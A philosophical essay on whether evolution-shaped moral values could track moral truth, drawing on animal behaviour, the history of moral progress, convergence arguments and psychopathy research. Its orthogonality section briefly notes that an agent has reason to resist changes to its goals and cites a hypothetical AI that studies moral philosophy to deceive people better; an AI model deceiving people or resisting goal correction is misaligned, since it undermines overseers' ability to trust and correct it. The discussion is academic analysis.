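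Octopuses seem to be a counterexample. Most live alone and die within a few years. A mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so octopuses don't learn from their parents. Yet they can open jars and find their way through mazes, and one species carries coconut shells around to hide in. An animal can evidently become good at solving problems without a social life or a childhood. But moral argument as we know it depends on language and on ideas that people pass on, and it is hard to see how solitary animals would get either. So octopuses refute the argument as a claim about all intelligence, but it may still hold for the kind that moral thought requires.

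Crows support the argument better. New Caledonian crows make tools from twigs and leaves, and their young stay with their parents for many months. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived more than 300 million years ago and was probably not very clever, so large brains and long childhoods seem to have evolved together at least twice.

Dolphins also have long childhoods and cooperate a great deal. Simon Fitzpatrick lists them among the animals that appear to punish companions for breaking the rules of play. But these traits may do little to rule out values very different from ours. Killer whales are the largest species of dolphin, and *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* reports that observers saw a female help her adult son to kill an unrelated infant. The argument treats devotion to one's own child and the ability to cooperate as steps towards a recognisable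 morality, but both contributed to this killing.

Spotted hyenas are an even clearer case. They live in clans of several families, inherit their rank, rely on relatives for support in conflicts and keep their cubs in a shared den. Brown, Pioon and colleagues (2021), in *Infanticide by Females Is a Leading Source of Juvenile Mortality*, used 30 years of observations covering 1,643 births to estimate that infanticide causes 24% of deaths in the first year and kills one in ten hyenas born. Every killer they saw was an adult female hyena. Their evidence best fits the explanation that families kill one another's cubs to protect their own status.

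Hyenas aren't the only mammals whose females kill infants. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a comparison by Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard, who found reports of this in 89 of 289 mammal species, more commonly in those that live in groups. Group living gives an animal rivals as well as neighbours to cooperate with. The need to cooperate limits how badly animals can treat those whose help they need, but they may not need the help of a low-ranking neighbour's cub.

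It is uncertain whether a hive species could become highly intelligent and keep its dispositions. A honeybee worker in summer lives for about six weeks, which leaves her little time to learn. A colony can also solve problems that none of its members understands, so selection might improve the colony without producing clever workers. Mole-rats live long enough to learn, but they may have little use for more intelligence in their tunnels. But humans became highly intelligent without losing their preference for their own children or their desire for status. Intelligence may have changed what our ancestors did about these feelings more than it changed the feelings themselves.

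We know of only one species that argues about right and wrong, so nobody can say with much confidence what else could have led a species to do so. The argument from intelligence gives good reason to doubt that creatures with the social life of lobsters could develop a conscience, and some reason to doubt that creatures with the social life of bees could. It gives almost no reason to doubt that creatures with the social life of hyenas or chimpanzees could.

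### Gould and Conway Morris on replaying evolution

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris drew opposite conclusions about how predictable evolution is, partly from the same fossils. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould described animals from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit about half a billion years old. He thought many of them had body plans unlike anything alive today, and he argued that nobody at the time could have predicted which would leave descendants. He thought that if we could replay "life's tape" from then, a small early change would send evolution down a different path, and nothing like human beings would be likely to appear.

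Conway Morris, who had studied those fossils himself, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution keeps arriving at the same results because only a few designs work well. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. He thinks something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve eventually on a planet like ours.

If Conway Morris is right, a species much like us would probably have evolved anyway, with values much like ours. A realist might hope for this, and it would also help a realist who relies on the claim that we could not easily have had different moral beliefs. But convergence gives this hope mixed support. Eusociality has evolved many times, and so, it seems, has infanticide, while an intelligence that can do philosophy has evolved once. If evolution repeats itself, we should be more confident that eusocial species would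 evolve again than that humans would. Gould's view doesn't settle the matter in Street's favour either. Different accidents would have produced different species, but those species might still have needed to share food and raise children.

De Cruz describes an ability that evolution seems to have produced more than once, that of keeping track of small numbers of things. Researchers trained honeybees to find food at a particular landmark in a tunnel with five identical ones. The bees were very accurate up to the third landmark but more erratic at the fourth and fifth. Salamanders that could choose between two flies and three went to the three, but showed no preference between three and four. Human infants have a similar limit. De Cruz argues that such abilities are alike in many distantly related species, and that there is evidence they evolved separately. By contrast, she thinks the dispositions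 from which morality developed differ substantially between species.

Selection would produce this pattern if it favored accuracy about numbers but favored whatever social feelings suited each animal's way of life. Three flies are the same number for a salamander as for a bee, but a stranger's child may be food for one species and a rival or future worker for another. The comparison therefore supports the premise that intelligent species would begin with different values. It is weaker evidence about what those species would come to believe, because none of the animals compared can reflect on its feelings. De Cruz notes that a realist could say that only humans have morality, and that other animals have at best some of the dispositions it grew from.

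### What human societies have in common

If cooperation limits what an intelligent species can value, we should find traces of this in human societies. In a 2019 study of 60 societies from around the world, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographers' accounts for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgements they found were almost always favourable. The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of the owner.

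The study is good evidence that people everywhere approve of much the same things. It is much weaker evidence about how they rank those things when they conflict. Two societies that both admire loyalty to family and fairness to strangers may still disagree about whether an official who gives his cousin a job has done wrong. Curry and colleagues also looked for forms of cooperation they had chosen beforehand, so they couldn't have discovered how much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. And all 60 societies are human and share recent ancestors, so their agreement can't show that bees would agree too. However, Curry's theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation gives some reason to expect agreement from any social species that faced the same problems.

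Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) studied how people punish unfairness by having members of 15 societies, including foragers, herders and American students, play games with real money. In one game, a player divided a sum with another, and a third person with no stake in the division could give up some of her own money to fine the divider. In every society, people were more willing to punish the more unequal the division was. But how much they punished varied widely, and people tended to share more generously in societies where they punished more. Willingness to punish at one's own expense therefore looks like part of human nature, while culture seems to strongly influence how much unfairness people tolerate.

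De Cruz says that some moral concerns came from the peculiarities of human evolution. Her examples are punishing those who break social norms and thinking it good to help unrelated strangers. She says other primates don't have such sentiments. If so, a species could be as closely related to us as chimpanzees are and still lack some of the feelings on which human morality depends.

Other researchers see more continuity between humans and other primates. Simon Fitzpatrick reports evidence that chimpanzees police behaviour in their communities, and that uninvolved bystanders protest loudly and step in when another chimpanzee attacks an infant. Chimpanzees also console the losers of fights. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys refused to press a lever that gave them food, some almost to the point of starvation, once they found that it also shocked another monkey. They may have felt something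 like sympathy, or they may simply have disliked the other monkey's reaction. Fitzpatrick thinks the debate over whether this counts as morality is mostly about what the word means, since people on both sides largely agree about the behaviour.

His review probably shows that De Cruz's contrast is too sharp, at least for policing. But the species that protests at attacks on infants also kills some infants. Even Bekoff and Pierce, who are among the most willing to attribute morality to animals, say that its content varies between species, so chimpanzees and wolves probably have quite different norms. We can therefore accept that many animals have the beginnings of a conscience and still expect their intelligent descendants to disagree about what conscience requires.

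Nearly every highly intelligent social species may well share a core of values, plausibly including an aversion to injury, some care for the young, some willingness to return favours and some hostility to cheats. If so, their values would start closer together than Darwin's bee example suggests.

Even if selection gave every intelligent species the same core values, those values need not be true. The same pressures would probably also lead each species to favour relatives and allies over outsiders, whether its members live in hives, clans or villages. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right to reject partiality, all these species would start with the same mistake, and their agreement would not help them discover it.

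## Whether moral history shows people converging on the truth

If favouring one's own group is a mistake that every intelligent species would start with, human history may show whether a species can reason its way out of it. People have changed their minds about slavery, torture and the status of women, and some realists, including Michael Smith, think these changes happened because people discovered moral truths. If these realists are right, Street is wrong to doubt that reasoning can take us beyond the values evolution gave us.

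### Huemer's argument from moral progress

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have become more *liberal* over many centuries and in nearly every country. By this he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes needless violence and coercion. His evidence includes these changes:

- In small-scale societies without a state, people die at the hands of other people in an estimated 10 to 30% of cases. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.
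- Medieval courts could put people to death for stealing cabbages, and interrogators tortured suspected witches until they named others. Europe and most of the world have since abolished torture.
- Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves. Today slavery is illegal in every country, mostly because of laws passed in the last two hundred years.
- In 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Women began to gain the vote in many countries around 1920.

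Huemer thinks natural selection is far too slow to explain the shift toward liberal values. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, for example, and genes for racism could not have disappeared within that decade. He also doubts that the same genes produce liberal values in people who are rich and secure, because aristocrats were rich and secure and oppressed everyone else. Culture explains why a child today grows up thinking slavery is wrong, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction on so many issues. If industry made slavery unprofitable, and unrelated causes made women's suffrage popular and war seem less glorious, it would be a large coincidence that all these changes went in the same direction.

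His own explanation assumes that reason gives us some moral knowledge, which bias and upbringing distort. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some, but rarely all, of their society's mistakes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but thought that nobody should tolerate atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so they often win, and the next generation of reformers can build on what they changed. The injustice of slavery then helps explain abolition, even though the injustice doesn't cause anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would come to see it as unjust and abolish it.

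Huemer thinks early societies had badly misguided values and that we may still lack a great deal of moral knowledge. If he is right, human preferences started far from the moral truth and have slowly moved closer to it, but they may still not match it.

### Judging progress by our own values

People who judge their history by the values it gave them will usually approve of it. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the peoples of Scandinavia became Christian. A Danish bishop could have listed the pagan customs they had given up and said, much as Huemer does, that they changed because they had come to see the truth. Patrick Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* instead attributes the conversion to the threat the Danes faced from the Germans and the great wealth of the Christians they met.

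Huemer acknowledges that it would be illegitimate bootstrapping to use moral beliefs we got from our culture to show that our culture is especially good at morality. He means to start only from the fact of convergence, which someone could accept without approving of liberal values. But he still has to choose which changes to count. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, grants that the trend is real but thinks we see it partly because of selection bias and a Western perspective.

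Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but factory farming is an obvious candidate. Over the past century, farmers in many countries have moved animals into crowded sheds and cages and raised far more of them. If an animal's pain matters as much as equal pain in a human, this change may outweigh much of the progress on Huemer's list.

Concern for animals has grown along with factory farming, so attitudes and practice have moved in opposite directions. Huemer could reply that practice will catch up, as it did with slavery, and he may be right. But if he counts falling murder rates as evidence for the trend, he can't dismiss factory farming as only a practice.

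### Whether the changes were independent

Hopster thinks the coincidence is much smaller than Huemer supposes, because the changes influenced one another. Slavery was often racist, so people who opposed either slavery or racism had reason to oppose both. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. After the Second World War, governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, so their agreement was hardly independent.

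Some invented figures show how much it matters whether societies influenced one another. Suppose a society has an 80% chance of becoming more liberal if people are discovering moral truths, and a 60% chance if they aren't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that people are discovering moral truths, and then sees one society become more liberal, should raise her confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If ten societies became more liberal without influencing one another, she should be about 95% confident. But if nine of them copied the first, she should still be only about 57% confident.

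Copying doesn't explain why the values that spread were liberal ones. Hopster attributes this to shared causes, such as growing wealth and better education, and to the need for strangers to cooperate in a global economy. He also thinks people dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may change her mind when a friend asks her what the difference is. Hopster admits that this dislike of inconsistency could equally make people less inclusive, so it explains the liberal direction only together with the other causes.

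Hopster also asks why abolition came so late. People had argued against slavery long before the nineteenth century, and if they had seen a moral truth, it is odd that they persuaded so few. He relies on Nigel Pleasants's argument that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a practical alternative. Hopster adds that moral change usually came from groups demanding their due, not from small circles of moral experts working on difficult problems.

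The point about timing shows that moral insight wasn't enough by itself, but Huemer doesn't claim it was. People who can't imagine an economy without slaves have a strong motive to ignore arguments against slavery, and a realist can say that wage labour weakened that motive. The point about interest groups is weaker still, because the victims of an injustice may be the first to recognise it. But if economic change explains when abolition happened, moral truth can explain only why anyone objected to slavery in the first place, and ordinary sympathy might explain that.

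One can accept Hopster's explanation and still believe that there has been moral progress. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer defends the idea of progress, explains it by cultural evolution and argues that realists can't account for it.

### Self-interest and sympathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, thinks Hopster treats the liberal direction of moral change too much as an accident. In his view, most people have always wanted liberal treatment for themselves, because nobody likes being bullied, and majorities that gain power tend to make rules against bullying. Every nomadic forager society that anthropologists have observed refuses to let one man give orders to another and requires people to share meat from large game.

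According to the anthropologists Cofnas follows, our distant ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the other males banded together against them. Equality among men then lasted until farming produced populations too large to manage without leaders. Hierarchical farming societies spread by killing or absorbing the foragers they met, whether or not anyone preferred to live in such societies. Modern liberalism is therefore partly a return to the earlier equality.

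This is awkward for Huemer because, if Cofnas is right, people lost much of their equality when they took up farming and didn't begin to recover it for thousands of years. His figures on violence are less affected, since foragers who treated one another as equals often fought their neighbours without mercy.

But those figures may have little to do with moral beliefs. Cofnas cites a study of skeletons from the Americas in which 13.4% of hunter-gatherers showed signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7% of people from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states. It is much more likely that rulers kept order in these states than that people discovered murder was wrong when they settled in cities. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but Americans don't disapprove of murder more than they did then. A Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his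 people were tired of killing but couldn't trust their enemies to stop. Cofnas seems right that falling murder rates are poor evidence of moral discovery.

Cofnas is less convincing about how rights spread from one group to another. In 1780 an enslaved woman named Bett heard someone read out the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries didn't extend equality to slaves immediately if they had recognised a moral truth. Huemer would answer that reformers rarely see the whole truth. Locke, for example, defended religious toleration but denied it to atheists. Bett's own interest in being free, which explains why she sued, also doesn't explain why the court agreed with her.

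Cofnas explains this moral change by empathy. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for slaves, and it seems to have worked. He argues that as societies became richer and safer, people grew more sensitive to violence and readier to sympathise with outsiders. He denies that sympathy tracks moral truth, because it too is a product of natural selection.

This repeats the original debunking argument. Skarsaune, who thinks pain is bad for whoever feels it, could say that sympathy makes us notice something bad, whatever the reason selection favoured it. So Cofnas can explain the history without moral truths, but he can't show that sympathy misled us unless the debunking argument already works. He claims only that convergence doesn't by itself support realism or anti-realism, and that looks right.

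### Arvan's reply to Cofnas

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for moral truths independent of what people want. But he thinks the same history supports *enlightened self-interest realism*, the view that moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their aims. For example, slaves are better off free, and their owners face revolt in the long run. David Gauthier, who held a view of this kind, argued that unrestrained markets harm everyone, for example through pollution, so rational people would accept fair limits on how they pursue their interests. If moral truths are about enlightened self-interest, people who pursue their interests sensibly will tend to find them. Arvan adds that historians could test particular versions of the view, because each predicts a different route to liberal values.

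Even if Arvan is right, the moral truths he describes depend on people's aims, so his argument doesn't help a realist who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone wanted. He also admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression throughout their lives, which makes it doubtful that his moral requirements apply to everyone. Animals on factory farms can't threaten a revolt. Bees that didn't mind serving a queen would have less to gain from equality than we do, so their moral truths might differ from ours.

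### Agreement without good reasons

Hassan argues mainly against Smith, who infers that there are moral truths from the claim that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Hassan points out that people can come to agree after an argument without having learned anything. They may like the speaker's voice or face, or be afraid of standing out. In a 1936 experiment, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to judge how far a spot of light was moving. Their answers differed widely at first but converged once they had to give them in front of a group.

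Rulers can also produce agreement. Under Islamic rule, non-Muslims had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and later generations could then come to hold the new norms sincerely. Physicists have incentives to agree too, but they also largely agree about which experiments would settle a dispute, whereas moral opponents share no such method. Hassan concludes that realists need a genuine history of morality showing that people changed their minds because they recognised good arguments.

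He goes too far in saying that the mere *possibility* of other explanations undermines the realist's argument. Almost any evidence has other possible explanations, so we have to ask which is most likely. But he is right that the realist needs historical evidence. Huemer describes how reformers could have led societies towards the truth, but gives little evidence that they did.

### What would count as evidence of discovery

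If societies with no contact had arrived at the same values, copying couldn't explain it. The foragers are probably the best example, since people in the Amazon didn't learn equality from people in Australia. But all of them were human beings who disliked being pushed around. If that dislike makes a society 80% likely to become more liberal whether or not there are moral truths, then someone who is 50% confident that there are moral truths should still be 50% confident after seeing even ten independent cases.

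Moral change that went against people's own interests would also rule out self-interest as an explanation. Huemer thinks the British gave up their empire because they had a conscience, and that Genghis Khan would have executed Gandhi. But holding India by force would have been expensive, so self-interest may also have favoured leaving. George Washington freed his slaves in his will, but only after his wife's death, when neither he nor she would need their labour. Concern for farm animals is better evidence, though sympathy could still explain it. Animals can't bargain, and people who give up meat usually lose something they enjoy.

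The best evidence for realism would therefore be moral changes that neither self-interest nor sympathy would lead us to expect, but there is little evidence of such changes. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57% of likely voters thought this was too much and 6% thought it was too little. Liberal values have spread furthest among people who could demand better treatment or were close enough to attract sympathy. Huemer can reply that bias against foreigners is especially strong, so we should expect people to overcome it last. His explanation and Cofnas's both fit what has happened so far. But if people eventually accept large sacrifices for strangers they will never meet and who have no power over them, self-interest will look like a much worse explanation.

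All of this evidence comes from one species. Bernard Williams allowed that ethical views might converge "at least among human beings", but denied that this would show they had converged on how things are. Even societies that have never met share a fear of pain, a dislike of domination and a capacity for sympathy. Any of these could lead them to the same values, whether or not those values are correct.

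Intelligent bees might have a similar history. Suppose workers in a thousand separate hives once laid eggs in secret, but over the centuries they all came to think this shameful and to care only about the hive. A bee historian could describe this as the gradual defeat of selfishness and conclude that her species had discovered that the hive matters most. If human convergence is evidence that individuals matter equally, the bees' convergence would be just as good evidence that they don't. We would learn more if bees and humans started with different values and moved towards each other, but we have no other species' moral history to compare with ours.

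## Whether all rational beings would converge, and whether humans would accept the result

Since we have no other species' moral history to study, we can only try to work out what intelligent bees would come to value if they reasoned well enough. Some philosophers think good reasoning would lead bees and humans to the same values. Even if they are right, humans might find those values so repellent that they would avoid learning about them, or would learn about them and carry on as before.

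### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith expects convergence because of what he thinks we mean by "reasons". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that what I have reason to do in a situation is what I would want myself to do there if I were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates well. Deliberating well includes vividly imagining what her options would be like and adjusting her desires until she can justify them as a whole.

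Street's account is similar up to this point, since she also tests a person's judgements against the rest of that person's values. But Smith adds that people who argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise assume that they can't both be right. If each meant only "a reason given what I happen to want", they would have nothing to argue about. So he thinks talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. On his view, if bees and humans would still differ after perfect deliberation, neither species has any moral reasons.

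This gives a condition for there to be moral reasons, but doesn't show that the condition is met. As *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains, realists can attribute much human disagreement to stubbornness, poor reasoning or ignorance of non-moral facts. That is plausible for humans, who usually share enough desires for a clear thinker to find common ground, but less plausible for a bee. If she made her desires more coherent, they would still be a bee's desires, and coherence alone doesn't seem to require her to care about her brothers.

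A stronger argument for convergence would start from something that every agent accepts. Alan Gewirth offered one in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts has a purpose and thinks it worth pursuing.
2. She needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so she has to claim a right to them.
3. Her ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent with purposes.
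4. Every other agent has the same ground.
5. So she must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict herself.

If this argument works, a bee who understood it would have to spare her brothers, provided that they act for purposes too. But she could reject the third step by claiming freedom only because the hive needs her to be free, and admitting that she would otherwise have no claim to it. An egoist could reject the second step, because she can want other people to leave her alone, and even threaten them if they don't, without thinking she has a right to be left alone.

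### Convergence as a prediction

Convergence can also be a prediction about intelligent species. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six possibilities without choosing between them. In the first, most intelligent beings have similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, and species that spread between galaxies tend to discover them. A species may need a lot of philosophical ability to spread that far, and the same ability could lead it to those facts. Some minds would still care only about something like making paperclips, but they would be rare or would lose out to more sophisticated ones.

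In Dai's second possibility, most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and be moved by them, but it shares control with other parts. These beings would share some moral values and also have values of their own. Dai calls the first possibility internalist and the second externalist. A commenter objects that the second is only a weaker form of internalism. This seems right, since internalist moral realism guarantees only some motivation, not complete control. If Dai's second possibility is true, humans and bees could both learn the whole moral truth, but neither species' preferences would ever fully match it.

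Dai's other four possibilities include no facts about what everyone should value. In one of them, the values a person reaches by reflecting depend on accidents such as which argument she heard first or whether she had coffee before she started.

The first possibility depends heavily on a link between spreading through space and discovering moral facts. Intelligent bees might need only good physics and a well-organised hive to build spaceships. Another commenter points out that intelligent beings could also share preferences because they evolved in similar ways.

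According to the *convergent morality thesis*, more than a tiny fraction of all possible minds would end up with roughly the same values if they became wise and well informed, and humans are among them. Someone can accept this without believing in moral facts. One supporter of the thesis gives it a probability of about 75%, up from 60% two years earlier, but doesn't think the figure is robust. He bases his view on how reflection seems to work in humans. Reflection often leads us to views that our earlier selves would have found persuasive if they had heard the arguments. It also seems sensible to move towards the opinion of a clever person who has thought about a moral question for longer than we have. If we had to hand someone control of the universe, we would care less about their current opinions than about whether they would work hard to find out what was right.

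The same supporter thinks that many human moral feelings developed because they helped people to have more descendants, but that reflection has begun to take us beyond this. If so, he sees three possible outcomes:

- Each human would end up with significantly different values (40%).
- Many humans would agree, but only because of peculiarities of our species (15%).
- Humans would arrive at something more universal, which some aliens would also reach (45%).

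These figures are hard to reconcile, because only the third outcome directly supports the thesis, and 45% is well short of 75%. His suggestion that minds could reach a shared aim by bargaining may explain some of the difference. But a critic replied that people who bargain still want different things, so bargaining isn't convergence.

The 15% also looks too low. The supporter considers the second outcome less likely because it requires human minds to be unusually close to one another compared with alien minds. But we should expect that closeness, since humans share recent ancestors and much the same fears and sympathies. His reasons all come from humans learning from other humans, so they support the second outcome at least as well as the third. Some of the agreement may also come from a wish to conform.

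### Whether intelligence can serve any goal

Nick Bostrom formulated the *orthogonality thesis* for artificial minds. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that the thesis is false taken literally, because an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could pursue a goal too complicated for it to keep in mind. But he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal. He cites Gewirth's argument as an example of the opposing view.

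Armstrong's main argument is that denying the thesis commits someone to very strong claims. If no highly intelligent agent could have the final goal of killing brothers, then no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. Human engineers would fail to design one even with a million years, vast resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy them if they failed. Humanity as a whole would also be unable to pursue the goal effectively, although people can pursue almost anything under threat. Armstrong finds these claims very hard to believe, and points out that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He also cites an online commenter's rhetorical question, which implies that getting better at chess would never lead a computer to start feeding the hungry.

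He adds that an agent usually has a reason to keep its current goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. For all sufficiently intelligent minds to converge, even those that foresaw the change and tried to prevent it would have to fail.

Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals, and he sets aside the literature on moral realism. An internalist moral realist can accept his conclusion, because a mind could be extremely effective without grasping any moral truth. But then she can't infer that the bees would find the moral truth from the fact that they have spaceships. She has to suppose that they have some further ability, which makes it harder to defend the premise that every species that reasoned well would find the moral truth.

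Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people who worry about AI tend to infer what is likely from the claim that intelligence *can* go with almost any goal. The same caution applies to evolved species. A brilliant bee who cares only about killing her brothers may be possible, but we can't conclude from this how often evolution would produce one. Selection would also quickly eliminate a species whose goals left it with no descendants.

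Some opponents of orthogonality extend the realist's comparison with mathematics. They argue that if a mind much more intelligent than any human discovered mathematical truths that we have missed, it would be odd for it to miss only moral truths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an AI that masters human moral philosophy to deceive us better, yet never uses that knowledge to question its goal of making paperclips. He thinks this is possible but far from obvious.

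Richard Chappell is a realist who agrees with Parfit that the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is irrational, but he doesn't think that intelligence would cure him, because the ability to avoid contradictions and weigh evidence is different from the ability to respond to the reasons there really are. Errors in arithmetic tend to produce contradictions if one follows them far enough, so a careful reasoner can discover them, but a false moral view may never produce a contradiction. Reasoning may then lead each thinker towards whichever coherent set of values is closest to her starting point, and nothing about the correct set need distinguish it from coherent but mistaken ones.

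This seems the better account of what intelligence alone could do. On this account, the bees could think for a million years without making an error they could detect, and settle permanently on the view that only hives matter. We could settle on something equally wrong. If Chappell is right, starting with roughly the right values matters much more than it would if every clever mind eventually found the truth. The coincidence would then affect our reflective preferences as well as our present ones.

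### People who know but don't seem to care

Some people seem to know that an act is wrong without caring. For *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism*, Shaun Nichols (2002) told students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students said that he really did understand that it was wrong. So the ordinary idea of moral judgement doesn't clearly rule out an amoralist, although the students may have meant only that he knew that other people think it's wrong.

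Actual psychopaths are harder to interpret. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, James Blair (1995) told ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals short stories about children misbehaving. In some, a child hurt another child, and in others a child broke a rule, such as by talking in class. Even young children usually think that a teacher's permission would make talking acceptable but not hitting. The psychopaths said that both would still be wrong, perhaps because they hoped to seem reformed. Blair had expected them to say that permission would make hitting acceptable. When they explained what was wrong, they also referred to the victims' suffering less often than the other offenders did.

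Internalists can use this result to argue that psychopaths don't make genuine moral judgements, and so aren't examples of people who make such judgements without being moved by them. But the result may depend on how Blair asked the questions. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to pick out the moral wrongs from a list of acts, and told them how many there were so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, though some components of the scores did. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people dilemmas about harming one person to help several. All three groups showed the same pattern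 of judgements.

The title claims too much, because both of the later studies could be measuring only whether psychopaths know which acts other people condemn. The studies make it harder for internalists to say that psychopaths plainly fail to understand morality, but they don't show that psychopaths sincerely judge acts to be wrong.

Some patients with brain damage are a better test, because they had normal moral lives before their injuries. In *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio studied a man known as EVR, who was a successful accountant until a tumour and the operation to remove it damaged the lower middle part of both his frontal lobes. He then went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice. Yet in the laboratory he could suggest solutions to social problems and predict their consequences. He also did at least as well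 as other people on moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life.

Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio (1990) had already shown disturbing pictures, such as scenes of disaster and mutilation, to patients with similar damage and measured small changes in their sweating. Most people sweat slightly more when they see such pictures. These patients did not when they simply looked, though they responded normally to a loud noise. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argues that such patients are counterexamples to internalism, since they seem to make sincere moral judgements that don't move them.

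Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) reply that the tests mostly asked what someone in a story should do. Internalism is about a person's judgment that she herself ought to do something now, and nobody tested that. The patients also manage their own money and careers badly, so they may have trouble making any decisions. These objections seem right, and not sweating at an upsetting photograph doesn't show that someone has no motivation to help. But the patients make it doubtful that moral knowledge reliably comes with much feeling.

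Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were sixteen months old. Unlike people injured as adults, these two reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that a person may need normal emotional responses to learn morality, even if she can keep much of her moral knowledge after losing them. If so, an intelligent bee without the relevant feelings might never reach the moral judgements that internalists say would motivate her.

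None of this evidence refutes Smith's version of internalism, on which a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or irrational in that respect. He can say that psychopaths and EVR are irrational, and a defender of internalist moral realism can say the same, since that view is also about rational minds. But if we count every unmoved mind as irrational, we can't learn from anybody's behaviour whether the view is true. We also can't predict what bees will do unless we already know that they are rational in this demanding sense.

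### Refusing to learn and refusing to act

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), ask whether most people with power would ever come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They imagine favourable conditions, in which humanity has survived and people can get advice from artificial minds that reason about ethics better than anyone alive. Even then, they doubt it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

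1. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so it would require much that they don't want to do.
2. If internalism is true, learning the correct view would motivate people to act against their interests, so they may prefer not to learn it.
3. If externalism is true, people may learn the correct view and not be moved to act on it.
4. If realism is false, there is no single correct view to find, and people who reflected in their own ways would probably reach different values.
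5. So it is unlikely that most people will agree on the correct view and act on it.

They find hints of both the second and third steps in how people respond to charity. Some of us don't like being lectured about our duty to give, perhaps because we might be persuaded. Others agree that they ought to give more and still don't.

The fourth step depends on how much there is to disagree about. Suppose two anti-realists both become utilitarians who care only about happiness. They still have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine could produce them most efficiently. If nothing about the experiences themselves settles this, Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement would be as unlikely as two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. The anti-realists may also disagree about how to reflect, such as when to trust a neat theory over a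 strong reaction to a case.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are not much reassured by human agreement today. Most moral views favour health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, and people have so far done little moral reflection. They compare this to two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction. The two will still be close together, but this tells us little about where they will be after a hundred miles. The supporter of the convergent morality thesis took the effects of reflection so far as evidence of where it leads, but this comparison suggests that we have seen too little reflection to know.

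The first step needs more support than they give it. The coincidence argument could supply some, since it implies that we have no reason to expect the truth to be close to what we want. A realist who accepts a third factor will answer that parts of the correct view are familiar, such as the claim that pain is bad. But familiar premises can lead to conclusions far from what people want. The mother who would save her own child rather than ten others already agrees that every child's death is bad, and she would still be horrified to leave hers in the fire.

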